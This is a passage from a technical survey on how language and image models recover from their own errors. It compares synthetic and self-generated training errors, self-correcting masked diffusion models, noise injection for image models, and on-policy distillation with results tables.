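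*Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (Zalouk, Counathe and colleagues, 2026) introduces the leave-one-out transformer, which is designed so that it cannot copy a visible token from its input when predicting that position. One stream of computation reads the text from left to right and another reads it from right to left. A third combines what came before each position with what comes after it, so the prediction for a token never depends on that token. Training can therefore include visible positions as well as masked ones.

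Zalouk and colleagues trained models with 170 million parameters on web text and scored the output with MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1. With 256 passes, their model scored 0.010 without correction and 0.408 with it. ReMDM reached only 0.348 with 2,048 passes. The score depended heavily on the correction rule. Always making the single most promising change gave 0.035. The design also makes the model slightly worse at prediction. On texts of 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 26.8, against 25.2 for a standard masked diffusion model, and the penalty from the architecture itself grew with text length.

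All these methods struggle to correct an error that later text builds on. Suppose a response reads "3×4=14, 14−2=12, answer 12". If we hide the first 14, the second is strong evidence for restoring it, so PRISM may give it a high score and a leave-one-out transformer may choose it again. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't fully capture reasoning errors. SCOPE and ProSeCo train on the model's own errors, but mostly among correct tokens. With half of a text masked, about 50% of SCOPE's training context is reference text and only 15% is the model's own. At inference, every visible token in the response is the model's own.

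### Compared with autoregressive models

In an autoregressive model, an error can affect only later tokens, which may include an explicit correction ("wait, 3×4 is 12"). In a diffusion model, it can affect every position that the decoder is still working on, including earlier ones. This helps correct the error if the rest of the response contradicts it. But Yu and colleagues point out that it can also entrench the error, because the model may become more confident in the wrong token as the surrounding tokens change to fit it.

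One test of this put the answer before the working, so that the model would be more likely to settle on an answer too early. The change did no harm with either decoder, before or after SCOPE. The test is inconclusive because the decoder could still have filled in the answer last.

Diffusion models can also revise less than the theory suggests. When D3IM generates text block by block, as most large diffusion models do, it re-predicts only the current block. Like an autoregressive model, it cannot change an error in an earlier block and can only correct it in later text.

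Both diffusion and autoregressive models seem to carry some information about whether their output is right. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) describes simple classifiers that predict from a code model's internal activations whether its program will work. Each classifier is measured by the chance that it scores a working program above a failing one, so 0.5 is guessing. The result was 0.70 for the autoregressive model Qwen3-Coder, nearly as good as for the diffusion models in the comparison, and 0.56 for GLM-4.5-Air, another autoregressive model. The models differ in training and tasks, so these results don't isolate the effect of architecture. It also remains unclear how to use such a signal to repair a program, even in a diffusion model that can still change it.

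*The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) is more pessimistic. It describes diffusion models that repeat an action such as "go to cabinet 1" after learning that it failed, and attributes this to attention over the whole sequence diluting each new observation. That explanation is doubtful, because autoregressive models also attend to everything written so far, and they get stuck in loops too.

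The closest thing to a matched comparison is of free-text quality. Schiff and colleagues report MAUVE scores for small models trained on the same web corpus, all with 1,024 passes: 0.76 for an autoregressive model, 0.04 for a standard masked diffusion model and 0.60 for ProSeCo. Kuleshov and colleagues report that remasking reaches 0.66 with 4,096 steps. Correction therefore closes most of the gap with the autoregressive model, but these scores don't show how either kind of model responds to a particular error.

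None of these studies gives diffusion and autoregressive models the same error and compares how often they reach the right answer. The comparison would be feasible because some diffusion models were adapted from autoregressive ones and share most of their pretraining. Researchers could put the same wrong number into the same solution, give both models equal compute and grade the final answers. They would need to test errors in completed blocks as well as in the current one, because the diffusion model can overwrite only the current block.

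## Do the errors used in training have to be the model's own?

SFT on correct responses never shows a model what to do after a mistake. Developers can address this by adding mistakes to the training text. If a program or another model can supply the mistakes, developers don't have to generate text with the model they are training, and they can still train in the single parallel pass that teacher forcing allows.

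### Learning from an error without learning to make it

The simplest recipe replaces one step of a correct response with a wrong step and then adds a correction. The arithmetic example becomes

> 3×4=14, wait, 3×4=12, 12−2=10, answer 10

To avoid teaching the model to write the 14, loss masking leaves the wrong tokens out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i} m_i\,\log p_\theta(x_i\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

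where $m_i$ is 0 for the tokens of the error and 1 for all the others. Unlike the masks in diffusion models, this kind doesn't hide anything from the model, which still has the 14 in its context.

The gradient with respect to the model's vocabulary scores at position $i$ is $m_i\,(p-\mathbf{1}_{x_i})$. The update raises the return rate $r$ by making "wait" more likely after a wrong step. Without loss masking, it would also raise the error rate $e$ by making 14 more likely after "3×4=". The model learns when not to write "wait" from the correct steps in the rest of the data, because the target after a correct step is the next step.

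All of this is useful only if practice on the supplied errors carries over to the errors that the model makes in use.

### Errors from a program

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether training language models on artificially inserted errors teaches them to correct their own. They took the idea from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on correct driving had drifted until the car straddled a lane line, and its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back.

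They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, on step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and to 4×4 Sudoku puzzles that can be solved by always filling a cell that has only one possible number. One version of each model trained on correct solutions only. The other version trained on data in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors at random steps. Each error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step, and the loss was masked on the wrong steps. Without this masking, a model that fitted the data perfectly would make errors in 20% of its solutions.

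Wu and colleagues studied the mistakes that models made after ordinary fine-tuning and wrote a program to imitate them. In additions, half of the program's errors were mistakes in carrying, and the rest were wrong digits or slightly wrong totals. To check the imitation, they collected 100 solutions with errors from each model and ran the program 10,000 times at the first wrong step of each solution. The program reproduced that step exactly at least once for 95% to 99% of the solutions.

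The training hardly helped. On 1,000 new problems, multiplication accuracy rose by less than five percentage points. In Sudoku it rose by about ten points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

To see why, they cut solutions off just after the first error and let the trained model continue. Some of the errors came from the program, and the others came from the version of the model trained only on correct solutions, as a stand-in for the model's own errors.

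| | Program's errors | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication: recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication: corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma, multiplication: recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku: recognised | 94% | 8% |

Even when a model wrote that it had made a mistake, it often wrote the same wrong step again. How often is unclear, because Wu and colleagues give inconsistent accounts. They report that Qwen, in multiplication, repeated the error in 25% of the cases where it failed to correct it. They also write that models which recognised an error without correcting it almost always repeated it, but by the figures above, such cases make up 63% of Qwen's failures (38 of 60 per 100 errors). Neither sampling with more randomness nor giving the correction more weight in the loss helped.

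I suspect such good coverage achieved so little because of where the errors fall, which the coverage test doesn't measure. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen solved 92% of the multiplication problems. With seven steps per problem, it gets about one step in 85 wrong. An error placed at a random step therefore nearly always falls on a step Qwen can do, and the correction is what it would have written anyway. Its own errors fall on the steps it can't do, and when it tries again, the same computation gives the same wrong result. Wu and colleagues tried more complex ways of choosing where to put the errors, without success, but they don't describe them.

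They considered another explanation, that checking a sum is about as hard as doing it. But checking a Sudoku move is much easier than finding one, and Qwen still recognised only 8% of the model's errors in Sudoku. That figure may be too low, because they counted any number placed in a cell with several possibilities as an error, even if the number was right. Some of the moves Qwen accepted may therefore have been correct guesses.

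Wu and colleagues think their result helps explain why reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own output, has been so effective at producing self-correction. But they didn't train any model with reinforcement learning or on its own errors, so they show only that the program's errors weren't enough.

### Noticing an error and fixing it

The return rate is a product of two chances:

$$r=P(\text{notice})\times P(\text{fix}\mid\text{notice}).$$

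For Qwen's multiplication errors it is 0.78 × 0.51, or 0.40. Training can raise the first factor and leave the second where it was.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations at every token, to push the text towards an unrelated topic. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 sometimes broke off with words such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. It did this and produced a better second attempt in 3.8% of all responses, while smaller models did so less than 1% of the time.

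Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses to teach the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to correct itself. Each response starts off topic, admits the error and then answers properly. The loss covered only the correction. As the share of these examples in the training mix rose from 10% to 90%, the model restarted its answers more often, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat.

Steering may partly explain the flat success rate, because it continued during the second attempt. When the researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter model the same off-topic openings with steering switched off, about 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. So steering may have limited the success rate in a way that no amount of this training could overcome. McKenzie and colleagues also tried only one training recipe. Still, counting phrases like "wait" is clearly a poor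 way to measure whether a model has learned to correct itself. Tsui's fine-tuning on reasoning traces did raise the share of right answers after an error, but those traces contained corrections that a reasoning model had made to its own work.

### Errors from the model's own failed attempts

A model's failed attempts are a free supply of its own errors. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, turn them into training data as follows:

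1. The model attempts each of 3,000 hard maths problems eight times.
2. Each attempt with a wrong final answer is cut off halfway.
3. The model continues from the cut five times.
4. The continuations that reach the right answer become training targets, with no loss on the first half.

This avoids the trouble that Wu and colleagues ran into with repeated mistakes, because every target is a continuation that the model has already managed to write. The baseline was training on the same number of the model's fully correct attempts. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in percent, with 6,000 training examples:

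| | Before | Correct attempts | Reflective Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 53.0 | 54.3 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 37.5 |
| Minerva (maths) | 37.6 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 36.5 |

Reflective Recovery beat the baseline on all seven tests for both this model and a 14-billion-parameter one, by an average of 1.4 points for each.

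It isn't certain that the errors are responsible. Nobody checked that the first halves contain any, and an attempt can go wrong after the cut. If the errors were what helped, a later cut should help more, because a longer opening is more likely to include the mistake. Cutting at three quarters of the length instead of half gave a better score on one test, the same score on another and worse scores on five. Chen and colleagues suggest that by then the reasoning is often beyond repair. The two training sets also differ in difficulty, because failed attempts come only from problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, while correct attempts include the easy ones. Training on correct attempts at the same problems would have separated the effect of errors from that of difficulty, and so would a version with synthetic errors.

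Chen and colleagues put more weight on how the methods scale. With 10,000 examples instead of 8,000, the baseline fell from 35.3% to 30.0% on AIME 2025, while Reflective Recovery reached 43.3%. But this 43.3% depends on a second round of data, made by repeating the procedure on attempts that had failed to recover the first time. With first-round data alone, Reflective Recovery also fell, from 40.0% with 8,000 examples to 33.3% with 10,000. The improvement seems to have come from the new, harder cases in the second round.

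The trained model also used "I was wrong" and "reconsider" more often than the baseline on AIME 2024 (88 times against 60, and 66 against 29). McKenzie and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to read much into such counts.

### Own errors against synthetic ones

The cleanest comparison comes from a retriever, a model that finds documents relevant to a question rather than writing text. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*. Some questions need several passages, each leading to the next, so the retriever's input at every step is the question plus the passages it has found so far. A wrong passage stays in the input for all the later steps, like a wrong token in a prefix.

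Retrieval has a great advantage for this kind of experiment because the right target is always known. Whatever the retriever has found so far, the target is the earliest needed passage it still lacks. Scheduled sampling has no such rule for determining the right target.

When trained only on correct histories, the retriever found a missing passage 67% of the time if its history was clean and 21% of the time if it contained wrong passages. Part of this gap arises because the retriever makes more mistakes on hard questions. Deleting the wrong passages from the same histories raised the success rate from 21% to 32%, so the wrong passages themselves had lowered it by 11 percentage points. After the retriever was trained on its own mistakes, wrong passages lowered the rate by about 2 points.

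Qiu and colleagues then varied the contents of half of the training histories and kept the other half correct. The score is the share of questions for which all the needed passages are among the top five.

| Second half of the training histories | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct | 44.6 |
| Plausible wrong passages inserted at random | 47.9 |
| The retriever's own mistakes, collected once | 48.4 |
| The retriever's own mistakes, collected again in every epoch | 50.5 |

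Inserted errors gave about half of the total gain. The retriever's own mistakes gave hardly more than that if they came from an earlier version of the retriever. The rest of the gain came from updating the mistakes as the model changed.

These are single runs, and the differences between the lower rows are small. The best method averaged 49.3 over five other runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the 50.5 looks lucky. Drawing a new sample from the same collection of mistakes in each epoch, which ought to do no harm, gave 47.0 instead of 48.4. The evidence for fresh mistakes is better on chains longer than those in training. On one such test, training on correct histories put all the needed passages in the top ten for 22.3% of questions, compared with 22.7% for mistakes collected once and 28.0% for mistakes collected in every epoch. The last method averaged 29.6% over the five other runs.

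Inserted errors worked here and not for Wu and colleagues partly because the ones used here were plausible. They came from the passages that the untrained retriever ranked highest, and Qiu and colleagues matched their number to the number of real mistakes. The task is also easier, because a retriever with a wrong passage in its history only has to ignore it and continue, whereas a model with a wrong sum has to notice the error and redo the calculation.

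### Small errors in images

Diffusion models represent images as lists of numbers, so their errors can be arbitrarily small. In training, the model learns to remove random noise mixed into an image. In use, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. If a step is slightly off, the next one starts from a state that training never produced.

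The early remedy was to add a little extra random noise to the model's training inputs. Ning and colleagues did this in 2023, and it improved the images, although the noise did not come from the model.

In *RAE-AR*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the same remedy to an autoregressive image model, which generates an image as a sequence of 256 tokens. Each token is a list of numbers instead of an entry in a vocabulary. They took these lists from three existing image-recognition models, which use 768 numbers per token, compared with 16 in a standard image compressor. They measured the results with FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

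| Source of the tokens | Correct context | Noise added to the context | Noise and rescaled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 15.1 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| SigLIP2 | 34.1 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| MAE | 67.6 | 22.6 | 9.1 |

The standard compressor scored 3.2 without any of these changes. Rescaling the tokens without adding noise lowered the training loss for all three sources but made the images worse for two of them. Exposure bias would produce this pattern, in which the model predicts better from correct contexts but does worse in use. Adding noise also made the generated images cover less of the variety of real images in all three cases, and too much noise made the images worse.

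A short calculation suggests why the noise doesn't have to resemble the model's own errors. Let $f(y)$ be the model's output for a context $y$, and suppose that an earlier error shifts $y$ by a small amount $\delta$. The output then shifts by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. Training with random noise of size $\alpha$ in the context and unchanged targets adds a penalty to the squared error, which for a model that already fits well is approximately

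$$\alpha^2\,\|J\|^2 .$$

The penalty shrinks the model's response to small shifts in every direction, including the directions of its own errors. Even a modest reduction can greatly limit how much error builds up over a long sequence. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and adds one new unit, the error after 50 steps is about 1,160 units. If each step multiplies it by 0.9 instead, the error never exceeds 10. Too much noise is harmful because the same penalty then leaves the model barely responding to its context, so it can't make good use of it.

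### Training on the image model's own missteps

More recent methods use the model's own errors instead of noise. *SOAR* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this to fine-tune an image model. Let $z_0$ be a training image and $z_1$ random noise, so that the correct state at noise level $\sigma$ is $z=(1-\sigma)z_0+\sigma z_1$. The model is usually trained to predict the direction $z_1-z_0$, and it generates an image by moving in the opposite direction.

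1. From a correct state, the current model takes one step, which lands slightly off course.
2. Mixing in more of the same noise $z_1$ gives off-course states $z'$ at several noise levels.
3. The model trains to move from each $z'$ to the original image, so the target direction is $(z'-z_0)/\sigma$.

With the usual target, the model would end up at $z_0+(z'-z)$, so the whole error would remain in the image. The new target removes the error.

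This is scheduled sampling with a corrected target, and it works only because the model's error is small. After one short step, the original image is still the most plausible endpoint, but after a large error it might not be, just as "york" is the wrong target after "los". Qin and colleagues therefore never let the model take more than one step. When they mixed in different noise in the second stage, which moves $z'$ further from its original path, scores for prompt following and text rendering both fell slightly.

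Ordinary fine-tuning on 286,000 captioned images raised the model's score on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects, from 0.63 to 0.70. SOAR raised it to 0.78 with the same data and number of updates, though each update takes more compute. Qin and colleagues didn't measure whether the images became less varied, and they didn't compare SOAR with plain noise.

*Exposure Bias Can Alleviate Itself via Directional and Frequency Rectification in Flow Matching* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with small image models trained from scratch. These are its FID scores on two standard image datasets, with the training time for the first.

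| Training method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Hours (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct states only | 61.6 | 14.1 | 166 |
| Random noise added | 60.5 | 13.6 | 166 |
| One step of the model's own, usual target | 61.3 | 13.3 | 228 |
| Four steps of the model's own, usual target | 63.7 | 12.7 | 228 |
| One step of the model's own, target aimed at the image | 59.8 | 11.6 | 228 |
| Correct states, more weight where the model's errors arise | 57.2 | 11.3 | 289 |

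With the usual target, training on the model's own missteps worked better than using noise on CIFAR-10, but worked worse and took longer on ImageNet. Aiming the target at the image helped on both, so what the model learns to do after an error seems to matter at least as much as where the error came from. Most surprisingly, the method in the last row beats all the others in the table without ever training on an off-course state. It uses the model's missteps only to find the parts of the image where prediction is weak. Combining it with the method in the row above, which does practise recovery, improved the scores only slightly, to 56.4 and 11.2. Huang and colleagues found that errors in the early steps lie mostly in an image's large-scale structure, which random noise doesn't imitate well. But the methods in the lower rows had more compute, and all the ImageNet scores are poor, so the ranking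 might not hold for a strong model.

### Is it the size of the error?

Noise works for images because errors can be small, and a good model should respond only slightly to small errors. Neither holds for text in general. If the correct token is "12", then "13" is as wrong as "14". A model must also respond fully to earlier numbers, or it couldn't subtract. A text model trained to be insensitive to its context would be close to the one Huszár warned about, which ignores the prefix. Uniformly random words did give a small gain in Bengio and colleagues' captioning experiment, but a captioning model can also rely on the image.

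The size of the errors doesn't explain everything, though. Wu and colleagues' program made errors of the same size and shape as the models' own, and the training still failed to transfer. Their models had to redo a calculation they had just got wrong, and training on more errors doesn't teach a model to calculate. These experiments suggest that synthetic errors are good enough when the model should ignore or absorb the error, but that the model's own errors become important when it has to find the mistake and redo the work. However, the experiments used very different models, and a direct test would have to vary the kind of error within one task.

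Research on speech models shows that the form of the error matters more than the medium. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that track a speaker's emotions through a recording and receive their previous answer as text with each new piece of audio. The audio is continuous, but the previous answer is a single word, such as "angry". One model labelled 72.5% of the clips correctly without a previous answer. When the researchers gave it each of the six possible labels in turn as its previous answer, with the same audio, its accuracy averaged 30.4%. The model adopted the wrong label 71% of the time.

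Adding noise to the audio would not stop the model from adopting a wrong previous label, and instructions did not stop it either. Liu and colleagues tried ten prompts, seven of which told the model to ignore its previous answer, but with every prompt it still adopted the wrong label at least 59.7% of the time. The remedy that worked involves no training. The model judges each piece of audio without seeing its previous answer, and a simple statistical filter then combines the new judgment with the previous one. The previous answer is worth keeping because, on clips with ambiguous audio, a correct previous label raised accuracy by between 17 and 41 points, although models adopted a wrong one between 26% and 87% of the time on the same clips.

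## Is it better to distil on the student's own text?

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own text, including its mistakes, with a teacher's next-token probabilities as the targets. It therefore needs a teacher that gives good probabilities even when the preceding text contains mistakes.

### The two objectives

Let $s$ be a context, and let $p_T$ and $p_S$ be the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities. Ordinary distillation uses responses that the teacher wrote:

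$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{off}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{teacher}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

On-policy distillation uses the student's responses, and usually reverses the order inside the divergence:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{on}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{student}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

The second objective removes the prefix mismatch by training the student on the kind of context it will have in use. But the teacher has to continue text it would not have written, which Wang and colleagues call reversed exposure bias.

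Comparisons between the two methods usually change more than the prefixes. Ordinary distillation is often plain SFT on the teacher's text, where the target is the one token sampled from the teacher (a hard target) instead of the teacher's whole distribution (a soft target). For a sampled token $w$, the gradient with respect to the student's vocabulary scores is $p_S-\mathbf{1}_w$. Averaged over the teacher's samples, this is $p_S-p_T$, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p_T\|p_S)$. Hard and soft targets therefore give the same gradient on average, but soft targets give it with less noise.

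The direction of the divergence matters more. In the reversed form, the gradient for token $a$ is

$$p_S(a)\left[\log\frac{p_S(a)}{p_T(a)}-\mathrm{KL}(p_S\|p_T)\right],$$

which is close to zero whenever the student gives $a$ almost no probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives "wait" a probability of 0.5 while the student gives it 0.001. The forward divergence pushes "wait" up with a gradient of 0.499, and the reversed one with 0.007. On-policy distillation is therefore good at suppressing tokens that the student likes and the teacher doesn't, and slow to teach tokens that the student never considers.

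*O2PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this slowness in practice. At positions where the two models shared fewer than 30% of their 16 most probable tokens, training raised the average overlap only from 26.5% to 28.2%.

### Swapping prefixes

They also directly tested how well the student and teacher continue each other's text. On MATH500, the 1.7-billion-parameter student solved 73.8% of the problems alone, and the 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 85.8%. The student did better when given more of a teacher's solution to continue, and the teacher did worse when given more of a student's.

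Some of the decline is inevitable, because a teacher given a complete student solution has nothing left to write and must score the same 73.8% as the student. Only the speed of the decline is informative.

In *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B solved 61.0% of harder competition problems on its own. It solved 28.9% when it started from the first half of a solution by its student, a base model that had not learned to answer questions, and 22.4% when it started from the first 90%. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a more capable student fell less, from 46.6% alone to 37.1% with the first half and 36.5% with the first 90%.

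They caution that length might explain the drop, because they ran no control in which the teacher continues its own prefixes. But we can work out what that control would show. If a model continues its own text with the same sampling settings, the whole response is another sample from that model, so its average accuracy is the same wherever we cut. Apart from any effect of length limits, Qwen3-4B would score 61.0% at every cut. The drop must come from the student having written the prefix, though we can't tell whether its errors or its unfamiliar style caused it.

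By the same argument, the student would score its usual 12.5% when continuing from any of its own prefixes. The lead of the teacher, Qwen3-4B, shrinks from 48.5 points when it starts without a prefix to 9.9 points when it continues from 90% of the student's text. On-policy training relies on the teacher's ability to recover, and by that point the teacher has lost much of it.

The teacher's probabilities can still be useful when its final answers are poor. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised this student's score from 12.5% to 31.5%, although the teacher solved only 22–33% of problems from the student's prefixes.

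Wang and colleagues' evidence for reversed exposure bias is weaker. They observed that the student is consistently more confident in its own tokens than the teacher is, and concluded that the teacher only suppresses them. But the same pattern would appear even with a perfect teacher, because the average of $\log(p_S/p_T)$ over the student's own tokens is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

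### Training the teacher, backtracking and replay

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train the teacher on student prefixes before distillation:

1. The student attempts each training problem, and one attempt is cut at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length.
2. The teacher continues from the cut and earns a reward if the final answer is right.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the teacher on its continuation only, so it doesn't learn to imitate the student.
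4. The teacher's parameters are then frozen, and distillation proceeds as usual.

Qwen3-4B's accuracy from half-finished student solutions rose from 28.9% to 49.9%, while its accuracy alone fell from 61.0% to 54.4%. These are the students' average scores on five competitions, in percent:

| Teacher and student | No distillation | Original teacher | Teacher after ordinary reinforcement learning | Teacher trained on student prefixes |
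|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B base model | 12.5 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.6 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.2 |
| JustRL 1.5B, DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.6 | 42.0 | not run | 42.8 |

The first row is the best evidence that the teacher's reliability on student prefixes matters, because a teacher that had become worse at solving problems on its own produced a better student. In the second row, most of the gain comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Each result is from a single run, and the 0.8-point gain in the third row could be noise.

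Wang and colleagues' method, MOTAB, instead avoids making the teacher continue from bad prefixes. The student writes a solution step by step, and the teacher scores each step by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the step's tokens. A step fails if its score is below $\gamma_0 e^{-\alpha H}$, where $H$ is the teacher's entropy at that point and $\gamma_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The threshold is therefore lower where many continuations are reasonable. After a failure, the method looks back for the step where the score dropped most sharply, and the teacher writes a correction from just before it. The training example consists of the student's text up to the failed step, a word such as "However", and the correction. The student therefore trains with its own error in the context, although the teacher wrote the correction without it.

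With Qwen3-8B teaching Qwen3-1.7B, MOTAB solved 33.8% of AIME 2024 problems per attempt, compared with 32.9% for on-policy distillation and 18.8% for SFT on the teacher's text. On MATH the scores were 79.0%, 79.2% and 69.0%. MOTAB roughly ties with on-policy distillation but needs less computation and memory. In a separate experiment with a larger student, removing the backtracking lowered the AIME 2024 score from 34.2% to 30.8%, a difference of only eight attempts out of 240.

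In tasks with several turns, where a model alternates between writing and using tools such as a search engine, on-policy distillation also has to run the tools again for every update. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, avoid this by replaying recorded teacher runs. The student writes only the current turn, after earlier turns and tool results taken from the recording, and the teacher supervises that turn. They bound the difference between this objective and the ideal one by

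$$\sum_t\Big\{2B\;\mathrm{TV}\big(d^{\,t}_{S},\rho_t\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[\epsilon_t]\Big\},$$

where $d^{\,t}_S$ is the distribution of histories that the student would reach by turn $t$, $\rho_t$ is the distribution used in training, TV is the total variation distance between them, $B$ is a limit on the loss, and $\epsilon_t$ is the error from trusting the teacher's probabilities. Fully on-policy training makes the first term zero, and replaying the teacher's histories keeps the second term small.

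The student's own histories differ more from the teacher's in later turns. The method therefore samples turn $t$ for training with probability proportional to $0.6^t$, so at least 78% of the training is on the first three turns. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task, teacher and student | Teacher | SFT | On-policy | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B | 55.5 | 46.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
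| Maths, Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 45.0 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Maths, Qwen3-30B to Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | not run | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Maths, Qwen3-30B to Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | not run | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Search, Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B | 40.4 | not run | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Search, Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | not run | 39.1 | 39.0 |

Replay uses no tools, yet performs at least as well as on-policy training, and each rollout is at least four times faster. In Liao and colleagues' maths results, the Qwen3-4B student started at 45.0% and gained least from replay with the 30-billion-parameter teacher, which was furthest ahead. These results don't support their argument that replay helps most when the teacher is far ahead of the student.

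An experiment that kept the teacher fixed and changed only the source of the prefixes gives better support for the reliability argument. The teacher's own prefixes produced the best student, and prefixes from larger or stronger models produced worse ones.

### Supervising only the beginning

Another remedy is to ignore the later part of each response, where the teacher is least reliable. Zu and colleagues compute the loss on only the first 20% of the student's tokens, with a modified divergence that gives more weight to tokens the student is missing. Averaged over seven tests, this beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 1.9, 4.8 and 5.3 points in three pairs of models. In the pair where they tested the two changes separately, both helped, but the new divergence helped more. Computing the loss on only the last 20% of each response did worse than computing it on the whole response.

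Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a finer-grained test in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and its base version as the student. Before training, the student solved 5.2% of AIME 2024 problems. The table shows its accuracy after 30 updates for each choice of which tokens to include in the loss.

| Tokens in the loss | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
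| All | 40.0% |
| First 1,024 | 34.8% |
| Second 1,024 | 16.0% |
| Third 1,024 | 15.8% |
| Fourth 1,024 | 22.5% |
| Last 1,024 | 23.8% |

The first 1,024 tokens alone gave 85% of the gain. If on-policy training worked mainly by teaching the student to recover, as is usually argued, later tokens should matter most, because the student's text has drifted furthest there. In the two-state model, training seems to work more by lowering the error rate $e$ than by raising the return rate $r$. However, the later tokens may also have been less useful because the teacher is weak on long student prefixes, and a base model may simply need to learn how a long solution should begin.

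Supervising only the beginning of each response can also make the student much worse. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on at most the first 1,024 tokens fell from 11.2% to about 1% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions. Guessing would give 25%, so most responses probably contained no usable answer. A schedule that began with one token and added 256 after every update avoided this drop. With that schedule, the 8-billion-parameter student scored within 0.5 points of full on-policy distillation on all five tests, using about 42% of the compute.

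### Does the text have to be fresh?

The student's text changes as it learns, so on-policy training normally keeps collecting new responses. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026), by researchers at Tencent, compares this with training on responses the student wrote before distillation began. The method recomputes the teacher's and student's probabilities on these stored responses, so only the prefixes are old.

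The main comparison used a 0.6-billion-parameter student and two different teachers. Each run used the same 48 questions, 4,800 responses and 40 updates. One version collected fresh responses every four updates, and the other used only responses collected at the start. The researchers then gave each model eight maths tests with a limit of 32K (32,768) tokens per response, and also scored the first 16K tokens of the same responses.

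| Teacher | At 16K | At 32K | Mean length at 32K, fresh | Mean length at 32K, initial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fresh ahead by 0.99 points | Initial ahead by 4.39 points | 12,011 | 21,736 |
| JustRL 1.5B | Fresh ahead by 6.15 points | Initial ahead by 2.07 points | 14,152 | 24,359 |

At 32K, the 95% intervals were 3.07 to 5.75 points and 0.49 to 3.67 points. These intervals account for chance in the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs, because each version was trained only once.

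Response length may explain this. In a later experiment with the same questions, the untrained student's responses averaged 759 tokens, but after 40 updates on fresh text they averaged 8,171. Training on initial text therefore supervises little more than the opening of the long responses that the model later writes. The model learns to reason at length but gets no guidance on how to end a 20,000-token response. This mismatch between training and use does harm when the length limit is tight, but with a looser limit the extra working seems to help. The end-of-text tokens in the short responses don't explain the long responses, because leaving them out of the loss in a related run barely changed the length (22,111 tokens against 22,343).

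The effect of using more questions depended on whether the text was fresh. Every run used 14,080 responses and 110 updates. Going from eight questions to 14,080 raised accuracy at 16K from 23.6% to 25.6% when the text was fresh at every update, but lowered it from 21.2% to 19.1% when only initial text was used. Collecting text ten times instead of once gave most of the benefit of fresh text.

The researchers also tried going back to the initial text after training on fresh text. The next table gives results, in percent, after 60 updates with the Qwen3-4B teacher.

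| Training text | 16K | 32K | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial throughout | 25.2 | 30.3 | 21,357 |
| Fresh throughout | 26.4 | 26.5 | 8,254 |
| 40 updates fresh, then 20 on a fixed set written at update 40 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 7,997 |
| 40 updates fresh, then 20 initial | 27.1 | 29.4 | 12,116 |
| 20 fresh, 20 initial, 20 fresh | 26.2 | 27.2 | 11,369 |

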